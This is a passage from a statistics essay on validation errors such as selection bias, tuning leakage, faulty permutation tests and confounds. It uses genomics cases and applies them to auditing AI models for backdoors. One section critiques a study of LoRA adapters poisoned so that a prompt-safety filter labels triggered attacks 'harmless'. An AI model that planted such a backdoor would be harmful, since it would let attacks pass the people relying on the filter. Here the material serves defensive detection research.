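Around 2001, several teams reported that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours with almost no errors. *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) checked this on two well-known datasets. One had 2,000 genes measured in 40 colon tumours and 22 normal colon samples, and the other was Golub's leukaemia data.

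Ambroise and McLachlan added genes to a linear classifier one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the leave-one-out error (the error rate when each sample is held out in turn and classified by a model trained on the rest). With three genes, this error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, similar to what earlier teams had found. But Ambroise and McLachlan had used every sample to choose the genes. When they repeated the whole selection inside each round of a tenfold cross-validation, the error was about 15% for colon and 5% for leukaemia.

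They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene could carry real information. When the genes were selected before cross-validation, a support vector machine still had a leave-one-out error of around 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. When they were selected inside the cross-validation, the error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing achieves when 40 of 62 samples are tumours. The bias was about five percentage points on the leukaemia data, where the classes are easy to separate, and more than 30 on the shuffled labels. Selection bias inflates a score most when the features carry the least real information, so selecting features using the test samples can make a useless detector look almost as good as an excellent one.

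In *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) used simulated data so they could be certain that the classes did not differ. Simon (2003) summarises the results in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*. Each dataset had 20 samples of 6,000 random values, and the team arbitrarily assigned ten samples to each class. An unbiased test should misclassify about ten of the 20 samples.

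- When the team tested the classifier on its own training samples, it made no errors in 98.2% of the datasets.
- When they selected genes on all 20 samples and cross-validated only the later steps, it made no errors in 90.2%.
- When they selected genes inside the cross-validation, the median was 11 errors.

Cross-validating only the later steps was therefore hardly better than not cross-validating at all. Even when every step was cross-validated, the number of errors ranged from 0 to 20. With so few examples, a correct analysis of pure noise can occasionally produce a perfect score.

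Simon also describes a real breast cancer study that predicted which patients would stay free of the disease for five years. Of the 44 who did, it misclassified 12 with improper cross-validation and 18 with proper cross-validation. The team reported both figures but put the proper one only in an online supplement, and the other received more attention.

Selection bias grows with the amount of searching. Lecocke and Hess (2007), in *An Empirical Study of Univariate and Genetic Algorithm-Based Feature Selection*, used six cancer datasets to compare ranking genes individually with choosing them by a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm repeatedly recombines promising sets of genes, much like the program behind the ovarian cancer test. Selection bias averaged three percentage points for the ranking and eight for the genetic algorithm. When the test samples were kept out of gene selection,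 the average error was 14.2% for the ranking and 14.6% for the genetic algorithm, so the more elaborate search did not improve predictions.

### Tuning on the test models

An auditor can select features correctly and still inflate the score by tuning. Most classifiers have settings that the auditor must choose, such as the strength of a ridge penalty. Auditors usually cross-validate the classifier with each candidate setting and keep the setting with the lowest error. That error is no longer a fair estimate, because the auditor picked it for being low.

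Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple argument that the lowest error estimate among several settings tends to be too low. Suppose K settings have the same true error, and each estimate is as likely to fall below it as above it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the lowest one falls below the true error is 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is 99.9% for ten settings. In practice, neighbouring settings make many of the same mistakes, so trying ten of them biases the lowest estimate less than ten independent attempts would.

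To measure the effect, Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 20 samples per class and 6,000 features. They tuned two classifiers on each dataset. One was a support vector machine with two settings. They selected its three features again in every round of cross-validation, so that only the tuning could leak information from the held-out samples. The other was the shrunken centroids method, which assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile and has one setting, which controls how many features it uses. The true error was 50% for both, but the lowest cross-validated error averaged 41.7% for the support vector machine and 37.8% for shrunken centroids. It was below 30% in about a fifth of the datasets.

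This bias of roughly ten points is much smaller than the bias from selecting features on all the data, but it could still make a detector with a true accuracy of 55% appear to reach 65%.

The number of features is also a setting. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* describes a severe leak, in which researchers search for genes using the complete dataset, and a milder one, in which they use only the training set to produce gene sets of different sizes but then choose among them by their test scores.

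### Nested cross-validation

The remedy for both problems is to treat selection and tuning as part of the training, and to repeat them from the beginning for each group of test models. This is called nested cross-validation. With 20 clean and 20 flawed models, it could work like this:

1. Divide the 40 models into five outer parts, each with four clean and four flawed models. Keep related models in the same part.
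2. Set one part aside and don't use it again until step 6.
3. Divide the other 32 models into four inner parts of eight.
4. For each candidate setting, hold out each inner part in turn. Select features and fit the classifier on the other 24 models, then test it on the held-out eight. Average the four results.
5. Take the setting with the best average. Select features again using all 32 models, and fit the classifier with that setting.
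6. Test this classifier on the eight models set aside in step 2.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for each of the other outer parts, and average the five results.

The five classifiers will probably use different features and settings. This is expected, because the result estimates how well the whole procedure works rather than how well any single classifier does. To get a classifier for actual use, the auditor applies steps 3 to 5 to all 40 models.

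With ten candidate settings, the procedure fits 205 classifiers, which takes little time when each is a logistic regression on a small table. Measuring the features usually takes longer, but the auditor does it only once per model. Every choice that uses the labels belongs inside the loops, including both selection steps of Huster and colleagues' detector.

When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation on noise, the estimated error for shrunken centroids averaged 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. This may be because they left out one sample at a time. The training set then has 19 samples from the held-out sample's class and 20 from the other, and a classifier trained on noise may predict the larger class more often, which is always the wrong one. Holding out equal numbers from each class, as in step 1, avoids this. Varma and Simon attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead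 of 40, but the size of the training set cannot matter when there is nothing to learn.

They also tested the support vector machine on data with a real signal, in which ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes. The nested estimate of the error was 35.3%, and the true error was 32.0%. Here the smaller training set may well have contributed to the difference.

### Which schemes are unbiased with few examples

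*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) tested five validation schemes on noise, using datasets of 20 to 1,000 examples with 50 features each. It tried two combinations of methods. The simpler one selected ten features with a t-test, which compares the class averages, and then fitted a logistic regression. The more complex one used support vector machines both to select features and to classify.

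| Scheme | Data used to select features | Data used for tuning | Accuracy on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-test split | training only | training only | about 50% |
| Nested cross-validation | training only | training only | about 50% |
| Only selection nested | training only | all | at or slightly above 50% |
| Only tuning nested | all | training only | above 50% at every size |
| Ordinary cross-validation | all | all | well above 50% in small datasets, still above it with 1,000 examples |

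Selecting features on all the data inflated scores far more than tuning on all the data did. When only the tuning used all the data, the logistic regression scored significantly above chance at 2% of the dataset sizes, and the support vector machine at 56%. Trying more settings increased the inflation for the support vector machine but made no clear difference for the logistic regression. The support vector machine's settings control how complex its boundary can be, so tuning them gives it more opportunity to fit noise.

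These results come from only 50 features, and the simpler method kept ten of them. In another experiment with 100 examples, the bias of ordinary cross-validation increased steadily as the number of features rose from 20 to 200. An auditor who starts with thousands of weights should expect a larger bias.

Vabalas and colleagues also simulated data with a modest signal, in which ten of the 50 features had an effect size of 0.5. The best possible accuracy on such data is Φ(0.5 × √10/2), or about 79%. With nested cross-validation and with the train-test split, accuracy rose with the number of examples and levelled off at about 77%. Ordinary cross-validation often gave 100% with fewer than 60 examples, well above the 79% limit. This inflation shrank as the dataset grew, so the scores did not follow the usual learning curve. An audit classifier whose score falls as the auditor adds similar models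 may therefore have a leak.

Published results show a similar pattern. In 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, Vabalas and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Leakage could explain this, but so could a tendency to publish small studies only when they happen to succeed.

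A single train-test split is as unbiased as nested cross-validation, but it uses scarce examples less efficiently. Simon's *Myths about the Development and Validation of Predictive Classifiers* compares several methods on simulated data with 40 cases and ten genes selected from 5,000. The classifier's true error was 7.8%.

| Method | Average estimate of the error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
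| Testing on the training cases | 0.7% | 1.6 points |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 9.2% | 11.5 points |
| Tenfold cross-validation | 11.8% | 12.0 points |
| Fivefold cross-validation | 16.1% | 12.7 points |
| Training on two thirds, testing on one third | 20.5% | 18.4 points |
| Training on half, testing on half | 34.5% | 18.5 points |
| .632+ bootstrap | 27.4% | 8.4 points |

The error estimates rise as the training set shrinks, because a classifier trained on 20 cases is worse than one trained on 40. Splitting the data in half would make a good classifier look nearly useless. The .632+ bootstrap draws training sets with replacement, tests on the cases left out and blends the result with the training error. Ambroise and McLachlan found the bootstrap slightly more accurate than tenfold cross-validation on their two datasets, but here it was far too pessimistic.

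Leave-one-out had the least bias in this comparison, but Ambroise and McLachlan recommend tenfold cross-validation because leave-one-out estimates can vary widely between datasets. In Simon's simulation, the two methods' estimates varied about equally. All the cross-validation estimates varied by more than the true error itself, so with 40 models even a correct procedure gives only a rough estimate of the error.

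### Scaling, references, layers and thresholds

Feature selection and tuning are the best-known sources of leakage, but any quantity computed across several models can carry information from the test models into training. It is safest to compute such quantities from the training models alone and then apply them unchanged to the test models.

Ceccarelli and colleagues followed this rule both when normalising their ovarian cancer spectra and when choosing features. However, they tuned four settings by trying several thousand combinations in cross-validation on the same 216 samples, so their 98.2% accuracy includes some tuning bias. This bias is probably small, since accuracy barely changed over a wide range of settings.

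A step that doesn't use the labels, directly or indirectly, cannot produce a high score from noise, because labels that are unrelated to the features are also unrelated to anything computed from the features alone. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation across all 40 models is such a step. It is still better to compute the standard deviations from the training models only, because an auditor who later receives a single new adapter will have to scale it with fixed numbers from the original collection. Scaling each class separately uses the labels and can create a difference between the classes where there was none.

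**Reference subtraction** is harmless if the reference is the published base model. If the auditor has no base model and subtracts the average of the 20 clean models instead, each clean model will be slightly closer to the reference than a flawed model is, because it is part of the average. With 10,000 independent noise features of variance 1, the squared distance from the average is about 10,000 × (1 − 1/20) = 9,500 for a clean model and 10,000 × (1 + 1/20) = 10,500 for a flawed one, each with a standard deviation of only about 140. The size of the "weight change" would therefore separate the two classes perfectly, even though the features are pure noise.

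Computing the average from the clean training models in each round makes the score unbiased but doesn't fix the classifier. The clean training models are still closer to the average because they contributed to it, while held-out models of both classes are further away, so the classifier will flag all of the held-out models. The auditor would have to leave each clean model out of the average it is compared with, or find the real base model.

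**The choice of layer** is a form of feature selection. An auditor might build one classifier for each of a model's 32 layers and report the layer with the highest cross-validated AUC. If the features are noise, each AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of at least roughly 0.09, and the best of 32 independent values would be about 0.69. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the inflation would probably be smaller. Comparisons of layers, summary statistics, latents or types of classifier all belong in the inner loop of nested cross-validation.

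**Choosing the threshold** on the test models can also inflate the accuracy. If a classifier gives random scores to 20 clean and 20 flawed models, and the auditor picks the threshold that works best on those same models, the accuracy averages 59% instead of 50%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues avoided this by testing on separate adapters.

The hardest leak to prevent comes from what the auditor learns from the test results. An auditor who sees a disappointing nested cross-validation score, drops a few features and runs everything again is tuning on the outer test models, and no program can repeat that decision inside a loop. One solution is to set some models aside until the classifier is final. Simon describes an international lymphoma study in which the collaborators used two thirds of the samples to try several kinds of predictor. They opened the remaining third only after they had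 agreed on every detail of one predictor, and they changed nothing afterwards.

### The tumour microbiome

A prominent cancer study shows how much damage processing can do before the data reaches a classifier. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues looked for traces of microbes in 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from 33 types of cancer. They reported that most of the cancers had their own microbial signature in the tumour and even in the blood, which raised the prospect of a blood test. Most of their classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), other papers had cited the study 610 times by June 2024, and it had been key to founding the company Micronoma.

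Sequencing machines read DNA or RNA in short fragments, called reads. Nearly all the reads from a tumour are human. The team compared the reads that had not matched the human genome with a database of microbial genomes. This gave a table with one row per sample and one column for each of 1,993 genera of microbes. Different centres had sequenced the samples, so the team normalised the table to remove differences between centres, then trained its classifiers on the normalised table.

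*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) reports two separate problems, the first of which is in the read counts. Many draft bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA by mistake. The database Poore and colleagues used did not include the human genome, so leftover human reads could match only the mislabelled bacteria. Poore and colleagues counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per bladder cancer sample. Gihawi and colleagues filtered out more human reads, used a cleaner database and found 36.

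The second problem was that normalisation had added information about the cancer type to the data. *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus, was the most important feature for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. In the raw table, 17,624 of the 17,625 samples had no reads of this virus, and the remaining one had two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A classifier could therefore find 90% of the adrenocortical samples, with few false alarms, by using a cut-off just above this value.

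To test the extent of this effect, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero, so the raw counts could not distinguish one cancer type from another. They replaced each zero with its normalised value and used the original study's code to train a classifier for each of 32 cancer types. The median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%. For 14 of the 32 types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

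The team normalised the whole table before splitting the samples into training and test sets, so both sets carried the same artefacts and the split could not have exposed this error. Nested cross-validation on the normalised table would have failed for the same reason.

The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, disputed both points in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). They wrote that the normalisation never had access to the cancer type. They compared raw and normalised data within each sequencing centre and found equivalent AUCs and similar important features. They also reported human contamination in only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases, and still found signatures of cancer type after repeating the analysis with newer methods.

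Their comparison within centres suggests that the raw counts could predict cancer type to some degree, though inflated counts may do so for reasons unrelated to microbes. The comparison is weaker evidence about the normalisation, because if the marks arose from differences between centres, they would largely disappear when each centre was analysed separately, but would still help a classifier trained on all the centres together. The 1% figure doesn't rule out inflated counts either, because a very large number of human reads can match a few contaminated genomes. In one bladder tumour, Gihawi and colleagues matched about 1.4 million pairs of reads to *Streptococcus* genomes. When they added the human genome to the database, the number fell to about 11,000.

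Gihawi and colleagues did not establish exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but a processing step can reveal the class even if it doesn't use the class labels. Suppose a method adds half a read to every count, divides by the sample's total in millions of reads and takes the base-2 logarithm. A count of zero then becomes −1 in a sample with one million reads, but −4.3 in a sample with ten million. If one centre sequenced most samples of a particular cancer, and sequenced them more deeply than other centres did, the transformed zeros would help to identify that cancer.

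*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, states that expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". The notice does not identify which of the two problems was decisive. Rob Knight, who led the study, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

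By then, more than a dozen other studies had downloaded the data, so the errors had spread. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used it to predict survival and response to drugs. They withdrew their paper in 2025, according to *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, and explained in their *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce their results with an updated analysis. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* later recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples from the same collection and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

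An auditor could make the same kind of mistake when combining models from several sources. If most of the flawed models came from one computing cluster, a correction for differences between clusters might leave a pattern that identifies them, even in weights that training never changed. The auditor can easily repeat the all-zero experiment by setting every raw feature to the same value for all models, keeping the records of where each model came from, and running the full processing and classification. Any score above chance must then come from the processing. When using shuffled labels as a check, the auditor should shuffle them before processing, since shuffling afterwards would destroy any link between features and labels that the processing had created.

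## Checking the result against chance

An unbiased procedure can still produce a high score by luck when there are few models. An auditor who gets a cross-validated AUC of 0.75 on 40 models therefore needs to know how often the same analysis would reach 0.75 if the measurements were unrelated to the labels.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test repeats the analysis many times with shuffled labels. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, applied it to classifiers of brain scans. For 20 clean and 20 flawed models, it works like this:

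1. Run the whole analysis with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the 40 labels among the models and leave the features unchanged.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including feature selection and tuning, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 999 shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the true one, add one, and divide by 1,000.

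If 29 of 999 shuffles match or beat the true score, the p-value is (29 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.03. The added ones count the true labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. The nested cross-validation described earlier fits 205 classifiers, so 999 shuffles need about 205,000 fits. At a hundredth of a second each, these fits take a little over half an hour.

Researchers are most tempted to shorten step 3. The auditor who used all 40 models to pick the ten best of 10,000 useless features then got 96% accuracy in cross-validation. If the auditor keeps those ten features and shuffles the labels only for the classifier, the shuffled runs average about 50%, and 96% looks highly significant. If the auditor instead picks ten new features after every shuffle, by the same faulty method, the shuffled runs also reach about 96%. This complete test reveals the leak but does not correct the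 score. In simulations, *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) found that the only valid way to run the test was to repeat the entire cross-validation on each shuffled dataset.

An auditor with a separate test set can validly skip retraining by keeping the finished classifier and shuffling only the test labels. This tests whether that one classifier beats chance. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that retraining after each shuffle instead tests whether the method can learn anything from the data at all.

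An auditor who tries several settings and reports the best has to treat the shuffled labels the same way. A brain-imaging study of sleep apnoea, *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*, tried ten different numbers of features. In each of 10,000 shuffles it kept the highest of the ten accuracies, and it compared the true accuracies with these maxima. (It shuffled only the training labels, a departure from the full procedure.)

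A p-value depends on the number of test examples as well as the classifier's accuracy, so a low p-value does not mean that the classifier is accurate. Golland and Fischl compared the thickness of the cortex in 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 without. Their classifier, trained on 40 people, had an error of 29% to 30% regardless of the number of test subjects, but the p-value fell from 0.17 with 10 test subjects to 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40.

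With very few models, a permutation test cannot produce a small p-value. For example, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels to three clean and three flawed models, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/20 even if the classifier is perfect.

The test also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every shuffled labelling would have been equally likely if the labels meant nothing. The common belief that permutation tests need no assumptions is wrong, according to lecture slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) justifies its label-switching test by assuming independent samples, but related models are not independent. If 20 people each upload ten adapters, and each person's adapters are either all clean or all backdoored, the auditor should shuffle labels between people, not between the 200 individual adapters. If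 the models come in matched pairs, the auditor should swap labels only within pairs. Three pairs then allow eight arrangements, compared with 20 if the six labels were shuffled freely.

### Confounds

A permutation test cannot detect a confound, because shuffling the labels breaks their link both to the flaw and to everything else that differed between the classes. In the ovarian cancer data, a classifier that detected the order in which the laboratory ran the samples would have scored near 100% with the true labels and near 50% with shuffled ones. The p-value would have been tiny, and correct, because the two groups did differ. Golland and Fischl warn that the test is valid only to the extent that the sample represents the population.

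If the auditor has recorded the confound, the test can account for it by shuffling labels only among models that share the same value of the confound. Suppose an auditor trains 20 models under each of two software versions, and 16 models from the first version and four from the second are backdoored. A classifier that detects only the software version has an AUC of 0.80. Only about 1 in 2,800 ordinary shuffles divides the backdoored models as unevenly between the versions, so 0.80 looks highly significant. If the auditor instead shuffles labels only within each version, every shuffle keeps 16 backdoored models in the first version and four in the second. The classifier still scores about 0.80 on these shuffles, so the original result is no longer significant.

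*Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* used such restricted shuffles to test for signal beyond a confound, shuffling within gender in one dataset and within scanning site in another. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, applied them to a classifier that detects Parkinson's disease from a phone's motion sensors while its owner walks. The people with Parkinson's were older than the controls, and age affects how people walk. The classifier's AUC was above 0.81, but when the team shuffled labels only among people of the same gender and age group, the AUCs centred on about 0.7 instead of 0.5, so age and gender accounted for part of the performance. In a subset matched for age and gender, the shuffled AUCs centred on 0.5.

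The team also estimated that the AUC without the confound would be about 0.66. That figure is doubtful because it relies on the centre of the restricted-shuffle distribution, which *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) later showed is not generally a sound measure of how much a confound contributes. Restricted shuffles can also miss much of a confound's effect if the groups are too broad, as they did when Chaibub Neto and colleagues divided age into only two bands. An auditor who sorts learning rates into "high" and "low" could have the same problem.

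*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents another test, which checks whether a recorded confound drives a model's predictions. In brain data from 1,865 people, the test revealed previously unreported confounds, and in several cases the standard corrections had not removed them.

No such test helps if the confound matches the label exactly. If every backdoored model comes from one software version and every clean model from another, shuffling labels within versions changes nothing.

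### When chance is not 0.5

Useless features should give an AUC of 0.5 on average, but some forms of cross-validation give a lower average. The best-documented case is leave-one-out cross-validation, which many researchers choose for small collections because each round trains on all but one example.

Leave-one-out cross-validation can give an AUC of 0 in the earlier example of 20 clean and 20 flawed models, even when the features carry no information. Holding out one model leaves the training set with one more model of the other class, as in Varma and Simon's test on noise. A strong ridge penalty shrinks the feature weights almost to zero, so the classifier gives each held-out model a score close to the share of flawed models in its training set. That share is 19/39, or 0.487, when the held-out model is flawed and 20/39, or 0.513, when it is clean. Every clean model therefore scores higher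 than every flawed one, which makes the AUC 0.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured this effect on random data. Penalised logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23, which fell to 0 with the strongest penalties. Random forests and a method that copies the labels of the five nearest examples averaged 0.48, because their scores follow the training average less closely. The same leak can also raise the AUC. An artificial predictor that ignored the features and output the negative of the training average had a perfect AUC of 1.0.

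The bias affects tuning as well as the final score. It lowers the scores of strongly regularised classifiers most, so an auditor who tunes by leave-one-out will tend to regularise too weakly, even though having few models calls for stronger regularisation. Nested cross-validation does not help if the outer loop still leaves out one model at a time. On 49 public datasets, each cut down to 50 examples, the median AUC of logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 with a corrected version.

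The correction is to remove one more model from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite the held-out model's, so that every training set has 19 clean and 19 flawed models. Holding out equal numbers from each class, as in the nested procedure described earlier, also works. If the classes cannot be divided evenly, some bias remains. Austin and colleagues advise against rescaling each classifier's scores by its training scores, a more obvious remedy that pushed the AUC above 0.5 for some classifiers.

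A permutation test that uses the same leave-one-out scheme has the same bias as the score being tested, so comparing the two is fair. An auditor who compares the score with 0.5 instead may dismiss a real signal. According to the NIMH slides, true chance in cross-validation is not biased, but Austin and colleagues found otherwise in simulations, at least for an AUC that pools scores from different classifiers.

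Careful balancing can cause a similar problem. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example from brain scanning that carries over to models. Suppose an auditor trains one clean and one backdoored model in each of four batches, using two machines. One machine always produces a feature value of 10 and the other 20, and the backdoor has no effect. To be fair, the auditor gives each class each machine twice:

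| Batch | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 |

Both classes average 15, so a comparison of averages correctly finds no difference. But if the auditor holds out batch 1, the remaining backdoored models average 16.7 and the remaining clean ones 13.3. The classifier learns that high values mean a backdoor and gets both held-out models wrong. It also gets both wrong when any other batch is held out, so its accuracy is 0%.

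Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the experiment's design variables and on simulated data with no signal. Here, the auditor would repeat the cross-validation with the machine's number in place of the feature. The result would be 0%, which would reveal the problem, whereas comparing averages would not.

### Nineteen statistics on a few adapters

Lelle's May 2026 study of LoRA adapters shows how much these calculations matter with real models. The adapters turn a language model into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or as harmless. Lelle backdoored some of them by adding a few training examples of attacks that follow a certain phrase and are labeled "harmless".

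The main collection had four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones, all for the model Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The backdoored adapters were trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, using three random seeds for each number. Every adapter changes 196 weight matrices. Lelle measured the size of each change, how it spreads over directions and how the adapter's two thin matrices compare in size, then condensed the results into 19 statistics per adapter. Lelle used each statistic directly as a score, without training a classifier.

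One statistic, the standard deviation of the size of the change across the 196 matrices, separated the two groups perfectly. A high value means that the adapter changed some matrices much more than others. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119. Lelle describes the gap between the groups as about ten times the spread of the clean group, but by these figures the gap is 0.010, about a third of the clean range of 0.028.

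Lelle then repeated the measurements on a larger Qwen model and on a small Llama model. These are the AUCs of six of the statistics:

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B, 4 clean v 30 backdoored | Qwen 7B, 4 v 19 | Llama 1B, 3 v 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size across matrices | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
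| Average size, attention matrices | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Relative size of the adapter's two thin matrices | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| Attention size divided by MLP size | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |

MLP matrices are in the parts of each layer that process each word separately. The best statistic on the first model was nearly useless on the other two, and four different statistics were perfect on Llama.

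The calculation used earlier for the ninth TrojAI round also shows how often luck alone would separate these groups. Six adapters can be divided into three clean and three backdoored in 20 ways, and for a useless statistic two of these give perfect separation, one in each direction. Since Lelle accepted either direction, each statistic had a 10% chance, and 19 useless statistics would produce 1.9 perfect ones on average. The same calculation for other groups gives these values:

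| Clean v backdoored | Possible labellings | Chance that one useless statistic is perfect | Expected number among 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 v 3 | 20 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 4 v 3 | 35 | 5.7% | 1.1 |
| 4 v 4 | 70 | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| 5 v 5 | 252 | 0.8% | 0.15 |
| 4 v 19 | 8,855 | 0.02% | 0.004 |
| 4 v 30 | 46,376 | 0.004% | 0.0008 |

The four statistics that perfectly separated the groups on Llama are therefore weak evidence. If all 19 statistics were independent, four or more would separate the groups perfectly by chance about 11% of the time. But three of the four measure the average size of the change in overlapping sets of matrices, so they are more likely to separate the groups by chance together. Both groups also used the same three seeds. A test that swaps labels only within each seed has eight arrangements, so its p-value could never be below 1/8. In Lelle's favour, all four statistics pointed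 in the same direction as on the first model. If Lelle had named one of them in advance, it would have had a 1 in 20 chance of perfectly separating the groups in that direction by luck.

If the 34 adapters are independent, luck is very unlikely to explain the result on Qwen 1.5B. Each statistic has a 2 in 46,376 chance of separating the classes perfectly by luck, and the chance that at least one of the 19 does so is less than 1 in 1,000. But the 30 backdoored adapters share three seeds. In the worst case, the ten adapters with the same seed count as one, which leaves four clean adapters and three backdoored ones, and about one of the 19 statistics would then be expected to separate them perfectly by luck. The adapters are probably much closer to independent than that. The four adapters with 15 poisoned examples differed by at most 0.014, while the average difference between the classes was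 0.046, so the seed seems to have mattered less than the poisoning.

A further experiment supports this. Lelle trained three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32 (the rank sets how many independent directions an adapter can change). The statistic that had performed best on the main collection separated the two groups perfectly at both ranks. This time it was not picked from 19 candidates, so the probability of perfect separation by chance was 1 in 20 at each rank and 1 in 400 at both, though the experiment reused the same three seeds. The threshold set at rank 16 failed at both ranks, missing all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagging all three clean ones at rank 32.

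On Qwen 7B, the seed affected the scores more than the backdoor did. In units of 10⁻⁵, adapters with seed 1 scored from 5.73 to 6.00, those with seed 2 from 6.14 to 6.38, and those with seed 42 from 6.23 to 6.42, so every seed 1 adapter scored below all the others, regardless of how many poisoned examples it had seen. The backdoor shifted the average by only about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation. With four adapters in one class and 19 in the other, an AUC of 0.645 is less than one standard deviation above the 0.5 expected by chance, and the best of the 19 statistics, at 0.697, was 1.2 above. Lelle attributes the variation to the adapters' initial weights, but the seed also determined the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples, so the cause could be any of the three.

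Even on Qwen 1.5B, it is not clear that the statistic detects backdoors. Lelle also trained one adapter each with three, five and ten poisoned examples. The trigger succeeded no more often on these than on a clean adapter, yet they scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean value of 1.052. Two of them scored above the averages for adapters with 15 and 20 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor worked at least part of the time. The statistic may reflect mislabelled training examples whether or not they produce a backdoor, or some difference between training sessions. Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps, so the number of updates does not explain the higher scores. A useful control would be clean adapters trained on the same extra prompts, including the trigger phrase, with the correct labels.

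Lelle acknowledges many of these limits. The study covers one task and one dataset, and its clean adapters all had the same training length and optimiser settings. Lelle calls a three-against-three comparison a weak guarantee and expects thresholds set on only four clean adapters to rise as more are added. Lelle concludes that auditors would have to recalibrate the weight statistics for every base model, and recommends combining them with tests of the adapters' behaviour, which worked on all three base models without recalibration.

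### Random features

A permutation test can show that a set of features predicts the label, but not that those features are special. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) shows how often features can predict a label without being special. Many cancer researchers had identified a set of genes linked to some biological process, found that the genes' activity predicted how long patients survived, and concluded that the process drives the disease.

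Venet and colleagues first tried three gene sets that had nothing to do with cancer. They came from studies of laughter after a meal, the location of skin cells on the body, and the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three predicted survival among 295 breast cancer patients. The team then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 did better than 95% of their random counterparts, and 11 did worse than the median. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival at the usual 0.05 level.

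This happens because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous, and the rate of cell division affects the activity of most genes. Venet and colleagues measured this rate with a group of genes whose activity follows a known marker of dividing cells. In the tumours, 58% of the genes on the chip correlated with this measure. When the team adjusted the data for cell division, the signatures lost most of their predictive power. Removing the known cell-division genes from a signature did not help, because so many other genes carried the same information.

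*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated sets were tested on only one group of patients, and that random sets would fail on others. Venet and colleagues did repeat their wider analysis on a second group, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the top 5% of random sets.

The result of comparing a gene signature with random ones depends on the disease, so researchers have to run the comparison on their own data. In pancreatic cancer, *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* tested over five million random signatures. Only 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, and none of those was significant in a fourth.

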